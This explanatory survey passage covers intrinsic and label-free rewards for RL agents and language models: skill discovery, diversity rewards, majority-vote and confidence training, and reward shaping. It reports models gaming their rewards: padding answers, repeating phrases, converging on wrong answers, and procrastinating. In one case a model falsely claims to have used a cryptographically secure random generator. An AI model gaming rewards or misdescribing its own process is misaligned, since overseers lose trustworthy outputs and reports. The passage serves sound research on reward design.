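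METRA was the first method to learn varied ways of moving for a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid from camera images alone. Previous skill-learning methods failed to explore in these tests. The floor was colored so that the robots could tell where they were, which made the problem easier. A user can also send the robot to a goal without further training by choosing the arrow in the learned map that points from the robot's current state toward the goal.

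*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) disputes the explanation for METRA's success. It shows that METRA learns its map by approximately maximizing a lower bound on mutual information, then trains the policy on only part of that bound, leaving out a term that discourages exploration. The paper's simpler method, contrastive successor features, does the same more directly and performed about as well as METRA on most of six simulated tasks. When the researchers restored the missing term, the method failed to discover skills. Mutual information can therefore help learn the map, but as a reward for the policy it has the weakness that Park and colleagues identified.

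Neither method can distinguish useful skills from harmful or pointless ones, and Zheng and colleagues say it is unclear how well theirs would work in environments with many objects and more randomness. Newer methods often rely on additional knowledge. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) learns to control chosen parts of the state with few side effects on the rest, and *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) starts from recorded movements. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) instead learns skills and the task together, so the agent's attempts at the task determine what experience it learns new skills from.

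### Measuring variety in text

Reinforcement learning can make a language model's answers less varied even when many good answers exist. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model recommended Amazon all four times when asked where to shop for a leather wallet, and it chose 53 four times when asked to pick a number between 1 and 100.

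The token-level entropy bonuses described earlier reward varied wording, which does not always mean varied ideas. *UpSkill* (2026) adapts the skill-label approach to language models, but most methods generate several answers to the same prompt and compare them directly.

The simplest way to compare answers is by their word sequences. Li and colleagues tested a reward based on the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in none of the other answers. Under this measure, "Paris is lovely in spring" and "In spring Paris is lovely" are completely different. When they multiplied this score by correctness and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math problems, the model often switched languages or added comments after its final answer. After solving one geometry problem, it wrote about what it had learned and how hard the problem was. Its average accuracy on four competition benchmarks was 22.5%,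 compared with 23.4% when the reward counted only correctness.

A second approach uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The distance between two answers can then be (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between their vectors. This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposite ones.

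Averaging this distance over all pairs has a flaw. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained a model to recommend cities, and two cities dominated its answers. They propose rewarding the volume that the arrows span, which they compute as the logarithm of the determinant of L + I. Here L is the table of cosines between answers, and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the reward from falling to minus infinity when two answers coincide. For four answers:

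| Arrows for the four answers | Average distance | ln det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1.61 |
| Two identical pairs, opposite each other | 0.67 | 1.61 |
| Two identical pairs, perpendicular to each other | 0.33 | 2.20 |
| All perpendicular | 0.50 | 2.77 |

The two opposite pairs have the highest average distance possible for four answers, even though they contain only two ideas. The volume measure gives a higher score to four different ideas, and in the experiment it produced the most varied recommendations.

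It doesn't prevent padding, however. When Chen and colleagues used it with a reward for correct final answers, the model solved the problem first and then added irrelevant text to make its answers differ. They switched to a learned quality score for the whole answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the resulting model got 76.3% right on the first attempt and 91.2% within ten attempts, compared with 76.8% and 87.9% without the diversity reward. A simple entropy bonus did slightly better on both, with 77.0% and 92.6%, but lowered the quality of responses to general instructions.

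The third approach trains a classifier on people's judgments of whether two answers are essentially the same. Li and colleagues define an answer's diversity as the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun on "bug", each of those two scores 2/3 and the other two score 1. The classifier matched people's judgments on 78% of test pairs.

After training with this reward, the Llama model gave 53, 73, 67 and 53 as its four random numbers. It also added explanations, three of which claimed that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator. Nothing suggests the model had access to one. The diversity reward may have encouraged such claims, because different explanations can make two answers with the same number look distinct.

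### Adding and multiplying

All three measures can give a high score to nonsense, so the way a developer combines diversity with quality matters. In the following example, both scores range from 0 to 1. The last column adds diversity with a weight of 10, but only if quality is at least 0.5:

| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Sum, weight 1 | Sum, weight 10 | Product | Sum with quality gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
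| Standard | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.80 | 0.16 | 2.80 |
| Good and original | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 8.70 | 0.56 | 8.70 |
| Unusual but barely adequate | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 10.50 | 0.50 | 10.50 |
| Nonsense | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 10.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In a sum, another 0.1 of diversity adds the same amount to any answer's total, so even with a weight of 1, nonsense scores higher than the standard answer. In a product, it adds 0.1 times the answer's quality, which is almost nothing for nonsense. Changing the scale of either score multiplies every product by the same factor, so no weight needs tuning. *GARDO* (2025), which trains image generators, multiplies for similar reasons. The gate also excludes nonsense, but above the threshold a large diversity weight can still favor an unusual, barely adequate answer over a better one.

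Multiplying correctness by diversity has drawbacks too. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a math problem: six are correct and use the same method, one is correct and uses a rare method, and one is wrong. Each common solution differs from two of the other seven answers, so its reward is 2/7, or about 0.29. The rare solution gets 1 and the wrong answer gets 0. The average reward is 0.34, so training makes the common correct solutions slightly less likely. Their reward would be above average if it depended only on correctness.

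Multiplying quality by diversity also requires quality scores that are never negative, because otherwise bad answers get a higher reward for resembling the others. An answer with a quality of −2 gets a reward of −2 if its diversity is 1, but −0.4 if its diversity is 0.2.

Another safeguard is to leave invalid answers out of the comparison, as *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) does when training a model to rewrite text. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) rewards diversity only in correct solutions and limits the size of that reward, because on hard problems diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness.

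### Results with language models

Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, multiplies quality by the classifier's diversity score. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts. The table gives its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges its answers, and the average number of distinct answers per prompt on a diversity benchmark. "Normalized" means that training divided the differences between rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO usually does.

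| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality only, normalized | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Quality only, not normalized | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Quality × diversity, normalized | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| Quality × diversity, not normalized (DARLING) | 55.2% | 5.49 |

In the paper's main comparison, DARLING's win rate is 6.5 points higher than that of normalized training on quality alone. When both methods use the same normalization setting, the diversity reward accounts for less than three points. Its effect on variety is much larger, although the benchmark counts distinct answers with a classifier trained on the same human judgments as DARLING's own classifier.

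Math provides a more independent test. For Qwen3-4B-Base, DARLING raised average accuracy on the four competition benchmarks from 23.4% to 26.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts from 53.4% to 61.0%. Variety helps on hard problems because the correct answer may be rare. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *RESTRAIN* that training on a model's own majority vote ignores such answers.

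Multiplying the scores made less difference in practice than the numerical example suggests. When Li and colleagues standardized both scores and added them, the win rate was 53.2% and the number of distinct answers was 5.23, both close to DARLING's results. Standardizing the scores keeps either one from dominating. *Forty Shades of Blue* found that adding them is riskier when diversity has a large weight.

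*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which combines a quality gate with numbered roles, which resemble DIAYN's skill labels. The model answers each prompt six times, with instructions such as "You are role 3". An answer's diversity is its embedding distance from the nearest other answer, so two identical answers both score zero. This diversity counts only if the answer's quality reaches a threshold based on five answers from the original model. Separate penalties discourage excessive length, bad formatting and switching languages.

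Adding the diversity reward without the gate increased variety only modestly at a weight of 1. Weights of 10 and 100 increased it much more but lowered accuracy when the model used its roles. Training on diversity alone produced the most varied answers, but accuracy with roles fell sharply.

The full method roughly doubled the number of different answers Qwen3-8B gave when asked 100 times for a shade of blue, from 18 to 40. For questions with one correct answer, a user can leave out the role. In that mode, average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. More than four fifths of this gain came from two multiple-choice tests. The original model scored much higher on these tests when it was allowed to reason first than when it was not, so the increase may not reflect much new ability.

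The scores can also overstate the added variety. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of the titles began with "The Night" or "The Midnight".

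## Rewarding agreement with one's own answers

A diversity reward encourages a language model to give different answers to the same question. Developers who have no answer key often do the opposite and reward the model for agreeing with itself, or for being confident. At first, this label-free training can work as well as training on correct answers, because the answer a model gives most often is usually its best guess. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, so after long training on many problems, the model's answers may agree almost perfectly and nearly all be wrong.

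### Votes and confidence

With majority voting, the model answers a problem several times, and every response that ends in the most common answer earns a reward of 1. Confidence rewards are computed from the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens as it wrote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compares five rewards of these two types. In the formulas, T is the number of tokens in the response, πₜ is the model's distribution over the next token at position t, yₜ is the token it wrote there, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

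| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among N samples, otherwise 0 |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ D(U ‖ πₜ) |
| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(πₜ) |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σ log πₜ(yₜ) |
| Sequence probability | π₁(y₁) × π₂(y₂) × … × π_T(y_T) |

At each position, self-certainty and token entropy don't depend on which token the model writes, while the last two rewards are higher if it writes a likely token. None of these confidence rewards depends on which token is correct.

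### From 40% to 93% in three updates

He and colleagues analyze what majority voting does to the answers to a single problem. Each update maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model, so a small β allows large changes. This objective has a well-known solution:

new π(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The reward is 1 for responses that end in the majority answer and 0 for all others. The update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). If p is the answer's current probability, the new one is

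p × exp(1/β) / [ p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p ].

With β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of 2.72 each time. Suppose the model gives one answer 40% of the time and another 35% of the time:

| Updates | Most common answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% |

The numbers are the same whether the leading answer is right or wrong, so training nearly eliminates the second answer even when it is the right one.

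The convergence theorem assumes that the most common answer never changes and that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the solution above. The probability of the leading answer then approaches 1. The final model gives only responses that end in this answer, in the same proportions to one another as before training. He et al. call this sharpening, because training strengthens a preference the model already had. If every update goes the full distance, the total probability of all other answers is eventually multiplied by exp(−1/β) at each update, a 63% decrease for β = 1. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, the decrease is about 6%.

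The analysis measures the KL divergence from the current model, so the reference changes with every update. If the penalty used the original model instead, the leading answer would stop at 64% with β = 1. A small β removes this limit. With β = 0.005, exp(1/β) is about 10⁸⁷. He and colleagues tested this value and found that the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

They checked the theorem's assumptions by training separately on each of four math problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. On each problem, the leading answer started with 7–15% of the votes, stayed in the lead, and had 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps. With only a few samples, chance can decide which of two close answers wins the early votes, so *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the feedback as a race between the leading answers. With many samples, the expected reward is the probability of the most common answer.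 This objective is convex, so it reinforces itself like the reward for certainty that kept the hallway agent in one room.

He and colleagues give a less complete argument for the confidence rewards. Their argument applies when more probable responses earn more reward, so training makes those responses even more probable. It doesn't cover self-certainty because that reward compares whole distributions with the uniform distribution U, but self-certainty also favors concentrated distributions.

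### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the roughly 17,000 math problems of DAPO-17k. One run used the majority answer among eight samples as the label, and another used the true answers. They tested both trained models on competition problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, and averaged accuracy over 32 attempts per problem.

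Early in training, majority voting did at least as well as the true answers. As training continued, the model's answers agreed with each other more and more, but their accuracy fell. Across all five rewards, nearly every setting tested for the sampling temperature, the KL penalty, the number of samples, and the number of problems per update eventually led to a decline. With the most stable settings combined, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

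Collecting more votes hastened the collapse. Runs with 32 samples per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer completed a full pass without collapsing. More samples identify the leading answer more reliably, so training also pushes toward it more consistently.

To see whether training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained the same model on 25 problems, one at a time, for 100 rounds each, using average log-probability as the reward instead of a vote. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became surer of its original answer or remained equally right or wrong.

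### Short answers, padding and zeros

Each of the five rewards fails in a way its formula encourages. Sequence probability favors short responses because every additional token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response earns 0.35 and a 100-token response earns 0.00003. The model trained on this reward became confident and wrote very brief answers.

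He and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens would reduce this bias, but the average log-probability is already one of their five rewards, and it led to repetition. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens of reasoning with a probability of 0.9 each, for an average of −0.105 nats. It then repeats a phrase for another 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.999. The average rises to −0.053 nats, although the reasoning is no more certain than before. Token entropy rewards padding for the same reason, and the models trained on it also repeated themselves.

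Majority voting doesn't reward padding, because it depends only on the final answer. Performance declined gradually under both majority voting and self-certainty, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. But a model can win every vote by always giving the same answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of answering "0" to every math problem. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) derives this outcome from the training dynamics. Since the same parameters produce the answers to all problems, making an answer more likely on one problem can make it more likely on the others, until the model gives it regardless of the question.

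### Why small datasets are safer

The number of training problems should matter if collapse requires an answer that spreads from problem to problem. He et al. trained on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, each for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more deteriorated. In three repetitions, the 32-problem run never collapsed and the 512-problem run always did. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. They suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing how it handles others.

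*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) models this effect mathematically. In the model, problems share parameters, so a small change that affects all of them can grow even if different problems favor different answers. Collapse begins above a critical number of problems roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ measures how strongly the problems affect one another. In a small language model, removing the shared direction of change prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Models that started confident did not collapse in Ding's simulations.

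Small datasets are common in test-time training, where a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without their solutions. When He and colleagues did this with the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and stayed up on both those problems and AIME 2024.

Training on a small dataset can help even when the votes are wrong. One experiment used 32 problems for which the base model's majority answer was almost always wrong, even though it had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answer, but the model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. In a smaller test, training on any one of six problems with mostly wrong labels led the model to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. These two were also the ones it had learned to solve when trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

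However, small datasets are not always safe. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a failure with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. The majority votes were wrong almost from the start, agreement approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

### How wrong votes can give the right update

Analyzing a single problem can't explain how training on wrong answers improves performance elsewhere, so *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) analyzes the update from a whole batch of problems. Each problem contributes a gradient, a direction in which to change the model's parameters, and training adds these together. At usual batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that problem.

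The effect of the errors therefore depends on whether they cancel across problems. Suppose each problem contributes one useful unit in a direction that all problems share, plus an error of one unit in a random direction. Over 256 problems, the useful part adds up to 256 units, but the errors add up to only about 16. If the errors have a common direction, they grow as fast as the useful part, and a larger batch doesn't help.

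Wilson and colleagues measured the gradients of five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters before training. After correcting for the random choice of problems, they estimated the cosine between the majority-vote and true-answer updates at about 1 for every model, meaning the two point the same way. They also corrupted the true rewards of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Flipping 20% of them at random left the cosine at 1.01, which is 1 within the margin of error. Flipping the same share, but choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, lowered it to 0.29. Flipping 31% this way made the update point slightly away from the right direction.

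Training results are consistent with this account, at least over short runs. The majority answer from the base version of Qwen3-4B was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as would be expected from drawing new samples without training.

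The two methods produced different results despite the matching direction at each step. On all of MATH-500, training with voting raised the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with true answers raised it to 84.5%. The errors at successive steps also had a small common component, so they accumulated slightly faster than random errors would. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps, far fewer than the 1,000 at which the most stable run of He and colleagues collapsed.

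Both this account and Ding's rely on shared parameters, although one explains improvement and the other collapse. They are compatible if training strengthens whatever the problems have in common, which may be better reasoning early on and a tendency to give one particular answer later.

### Which models improve

The starting model makes a large difference. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems, with majority voting, self-certainty or true answers as the reward. With majority voting, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had received extra training on mathematical text, showed stable improvement, and it improved on both math and science. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as its responses converged on a single output. Self-certainty, one of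 the two steadiest rewards in the tests by He and colleagues, collapsed in every setting.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers, as judged by another language model. In related tests with true rewards on eight math problems, Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, but many of its correct answers didn't follow from the reasoning before them. To test this explanation, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further before the reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on worked-out reasoning let it improve under majority voting, and it improved more if it had first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the final solutions to the same problems didn't help it under majority voting, even after the mathematical text.

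He et al. use the time to collapse as a test of a model's potential. They define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the vote-based rewards match the true ones, which happens when nearly all responses agree on wrong answers. Seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Those that lasted longer tended to gain more from training on true answers, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training.

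Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness, so a gain in these models doesn't prove that the votes provided useful information.

### Softer votes and penalties

Giving every answer some reward can slow the feedback. If an answer's reward equals its share of the votes, the two leading answers in the earlier example earn 0.40 and 0.35 instead of 1 and 0. With β = 1, one update then multiplies the ratio of the leader's probability to the runner-up's by 1.05, compared with 2.72 under majority voting, so the leader's lead still grows, but more slowly.

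This softer reward favors common answers on every problem, including those where the majority is already right, so its errors are in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues tested a version that rewards the answer of a randomly chosen response, which is equivalent on average. The cosine between its update and the true update was 0.96, compared with 1.00 for majority voting.

RESTRAIN, Yu and colleagues' method, softens the vote by treating every answer as a possible label and giving more weight to answers with more votes. If no answer gets at least three of 16 votes, it sets all the rewards for that problem to zero and lowers every response's advantage by 1, which pushes the model toward different responses. It also reduces the influence of problems on which the original model gave inconsistent answers.

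The table shows average accuracy after training Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 problems. The first column covers six benchmarks, and the second covers only the four in mathematics.

| Training | All six | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 34.3% |
| Majority vote | 42.2% | 40.0% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% | 46.1% |
| True answers | 51.4% | 49.0% |

RESTRAIN almost matches training on true answers when scores are averaged over all six benchmarks, partly because it scored unusually high on a multiple-choice science test. In mathematics, the subject of the training problems, it is about three points behind. Removing the weights on different answers lowered the six-benchmark average to 37.5%, slightly below the score without training, and removing the penalty lowered it to 42.1%. Doubling the penalty sharply reduced accuracy, so it needs careful tuning.

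Computing the votes once and keeping them fixed doesn't solve the problem. Yu and colleagues got an average of 43.1% this way, less than one percentage point above ordinary voting. In experiments by He and colleagues, which took a single vote on each of 1,024 problems and then made 1,024 updates with the same labels, agreement reached 100% and accuracy on all three competitions fell to zero. Old labels are also less useful once the model has changed. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps of training, labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as new ones but produced only 63% of the useful update, compared with 98% for new labels.

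*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* rewards responses whose intermediate steps already point toward their own final answer instead of another candidate. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 51.2% on MATH-500 when trained this way, compared with 51.8% when trained on true answers. *Don't Peek at the Answer* keeps the vote but uses it to directly train only the reasoning, not the text of the answer. The paper proves that this removes the shared-answer collapse in its theoretical model of training. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that safeguards of this general kind reduce the reinforcement of mistakes but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

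Confidence rewards can also be corrected for length. Wilson and colleagues found that this raised the cosine similarity between the self-certainty update and the true update from 0.90 to 0.97 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. For two Llama models, the similarity after correction was only 0.76–0.79.

Rewarding confidence may be more useful when combined with a reward for correctness. *Know When to Explore* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence term to the correctness reward. The term is meant to penalize confidence on problems the model fails more than 40% of the time and reward it on easier ones. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, this raised accuracy by 2.9 points on AIME 2024 and 1.3 points on AIME 2025. However, the paper's formula for certainty is the negative average log-probability, which is higher for less confident responses, so implementing it as written would have the opposite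 effect.

### Checking answers from outside

Agreement with other models gives a signal that depends only partly on the trained model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tests this by fine-tuning a model on only the solutions it generates that match the consensus of other models. This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three benchmarks by 8.5, 5.7 and 2.7 points. Selecting solutions by the model's own majority raised it by 9.0, 3.7 and 3.3 points, so neither method was consistently better. Other models may also make the same systematic errors, which don't cancel out in a batch.

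A check works better when verifying an answer is easier than finding it. He et al. used Countdown, the number-combining task. The model proposed an expression and then, when prompted separately, judged whether it was correct, and this verdict was the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found incorrect expressions that its own check accepted, but they later recovered while true performance kept rising. For models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, this method reached higher accuracy than the average log-probability reward.

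The check still depended on the model's abilities. The smaller base model learned with only one of two verification prompts. A version trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Running tests on programs or using a proof checker on formal proofs removes the dependence on the model's judgment, although an incorrect program can still pass incomplete tests.

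## How approximations and corrections change the incentives

Approximations and corrections both change which behavior is rewarded. Most objectives that depend on the agent's own behavior use a surrogate for the intended quantity. For example, a majority vote replaces a missing answer key, and a classifier's guess replaces exact mutual information. Designers often also add a correction to stop a curiosity bonus from interfering with the task.

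### Scores that can't exceed the target

The skill-learning method DIAYN gives a reward of log q(z ∣ s) − log p(z), where q is a classifier's estimate of the skill label z from the state s. The mutual information between skills and states has the same form, but with the true probability p(z ∣ s) in place of q. Adding and subtracting log q(z ∣ s) gives

I(S; Z) = E[ log q(z ∣ s) − log p(z) ] + E[ log p(z ∣ s) − log q(z ∣ s) ]

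The first average is the agent's expected reward. The second is the divergence D( p(z ∣ s) ‖ q(z ∣ s) ) averaged over states, which is never negative, so the expected reward can't exceed the mutual information. David Barber and Felix Agakov published this lower bound in 2003, and *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) compares it with later bounds.

For the lamp whose color follows the button nine times in ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A classifier that assigns 90% probability to the button indicated by the lamp's color scores an average of 0.53 bits. The average falls to 0.36 bits if the assigned probability is 70%, and to 0.32 bits if it is 99%. Underconfidence and overconfidence both lower the average score, so an agent can't raise it above the true mutual information by causing the classifier to make errors.

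This guarantee holds only on average over the states that the current policy visits, so individual estimates can still be too high. Some popular estimators lack even this guarantee. Poole and colleagues point out that MINE, which trains a neural network to estimate mutual information, gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, because it uses samples to estimate an average inside a logarithm.

An upper bound has the opposite weakness. Suppose a program knows how each button affects the lamp but has only a guess q for how often each color appears overall. Its score is

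E[ log p(color ∣ button) − log q(color) ] = mutual information + D( p(color) ‖ q(color) )

If the lamp is disconnected from the buttons and shows red nine times in ten, the mutual information is zero, but the score is still 0.53 bits if q gives red a probability of 50%. An agent can raise the score to 1 bit by making the lamp always show red, although the buttons still do nothing. The score stays inflated until q is refitted to the lamp's behavior.

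Upper bounds are the right choice for keeping a quantity small. Poole and colleagues describe using them to limit how much information a network's internal representation carries. A designer who wants to limit an agent's influence needs an upper bound for the same reason. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) estimates empowerment with a lower bound, using a network that predicts the agent's actions from the states before and after them. Penalizing that estimate would reward the agent for exerting influence in ways the network can't decode.

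Upper bounds also tend to require more knowledge than lower bounds. According to *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023), a classifier can supply both kinds of bound, with D(q ‖ p) as the gap for the upper one. Computing this upper bound requires the true probability of each state given the skill, while the lower bound needs only samples.

### A classifier in an unfamiliar room

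The classifier's errors lower the agent's reward, so the agent loses reward by visiting states the classifier hasn't been trained on. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021) call this pessimistic exploration in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*. With ten skills, the agent receives a reward of 2.20 nats in a state where the classifier assigns 90% probability to the true label. In a new room, the reward is zero if the classifier assigns equal probability to every skill, and -2.30 nats if it is confidently wrong and assigns the true label only 1%. The agent therefore has a reason to turn back, even if its ten skills would soon be easy to tell apart there.

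The remedy, DISDAIN, trains several classifiers and adds a bonus for their disagreement, measured as the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Suppose there are two skills and two classifiers. If each classifier assigns all its probability to a different skill, the average prediction is 50/50 and the bonus is 1 bit. If both predict 50/50, neither can tell the skills apart, but their predictions match, so the bonus is zero. In a four-room grid and 57 Atari games, agents learned more skills with this bonus than with standard novelty bonuses.

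The combined reward is no longer a lower bound on the mutual information, since the disagreement bonus can push it above that value. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) objects that the first skills to reach a new area use up the bonus there, which leaves the others with little reason to follow.

### Learning progress as an upper bound

The reward r in Learning Progress Monitoring, multiplied by a constant c, is an upper bound on the information gain. The proof by Hou and colleagues implies an exact formula for the gap:

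c × r = D(after ‖ before) + D(before ‖ after) + (best fit − average fit)

"Before" and "after" refer to the agent's beliefs, and fit is the log-probability of the new data under a model, averaged over the beliefs after the update. The first term is the information gain. The second grows when data strongly contradict a model the agent already doubted. In the earlier example, where the agent already gave the right model 99% probability, the second term makes up nearly all of the reward. Data that count twice as heavily against the rejected model double the reward, while the information gain stays at 0.01 nats. An agent that maximizes this reward would favor decisive tests of models it has already dismissed.

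The algorithm itself compares the new model with only one earlier model, and the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the gain. If the earlier model happened to fit the new data best, the reward is zero even though the agent has just ruled out its other candidate models.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

A reward that measures the wrong thing does less damage if it can't change which policy is best. Rewards that change the best policy were a problem before curiosity bonuses. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) cite the earlier example of a simulated cyclist that received a reward for moving toward its goal and learned to ride in small circles.

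In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to prevent this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Only the potential of the starting state remains, so the value of every action in a state s shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s), and the ranking of actions stays the same. Suppose the area near the cyclist's goal has a potential of 10, everywhere else has a potential of zero, and γ = 0.9. Riding in adds 9 to the return. Riding out on the next step subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so circling adds nothing.

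The sum cancels only if the last potential drops out. In an endless run, discounting shrinks it to zero. In a run that stops, the designer has to set the final potential to zero, or the agent gains by stopping in a state with a high potential.

An ordinary curiosity bonus rewards the agent for entering a state and never penalizes it for leaving. Setting Φ to minus the total bonus still to come expresses such a bonus as a difference of potentials. But that total depends on what the agent does next, so the term left over at the start differs between actions. As *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, intrinsic rewards may then change the best policy.

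Forbes and colleagues work out when an agent will procrastinate. Suppose it can finish a task worth 1 now, or wait on a square that it has visited n times and collect a bonus of α/(n + 1). Waiting for one step is better if

1 − γ < α/(n + 1).

With γ = 0.995 and α = 0.025, the agent gains by waiting on any square it has visited up to three times, but with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, it never gains by waiting.

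### Repaying a curiosity bonus

In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) let the agent collect bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtract them all, with each bonus scaled up by 1/γ for every step since the agent received it. From any point in the episode, future bonuses therefore cancel against their own later subtractions. Only the subtraction for bonuses already received remains, and the agent's next action can't change it. The longer 2024 paper generalizes the method so that each bonus can be subtracted after any fixed delay.

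The researchers tested both versions on DoorKey, a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The table gives results for γ = 0.995 and α = 0.025. "Centered" means they subtracted the average bonus first.

| Bonus | Average steps per episode after training | Training steps needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 634.8 | never learned |
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 6.07 |
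| Repaid at the end | 634.7 | never learned |
| Repaid at the end, centered | 51.2 | 1.26 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 37.6 | 1.18 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, centered | 38.0 | 1.19 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 35.7 | 5.86 |
| Repaid after 1 step, centered | 37.5 | 1.67 |

The agent with the ordinary bonus took about 25 steps longer than the best agents, as expected if it was procrastinating. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, where the agent never gains by waiting, it took only 37.3 steps. Repayment at the end without centering probably failed because the agent received many small rewards followed by a large penalty when the episode ended, so it learned to avoid reaching the goal, which ends the episode.

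Forbes and colleagues accept that a bonus should have no effect on an agent that foresees a later penalty that always cancels it. Their method helps because the agent learns about the bonus before it learns about the penalty, and it explores in the meantime. The bonus therefore encourages exploration early in training, and the guarantee that it doesn't change the agent's incentives applies only later, once the agent has learned to expect the penalty. With a longer delay, the agent takes longer to learn about the penalty, but the penalty must also be larger. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 requires a penalty of 2.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000.

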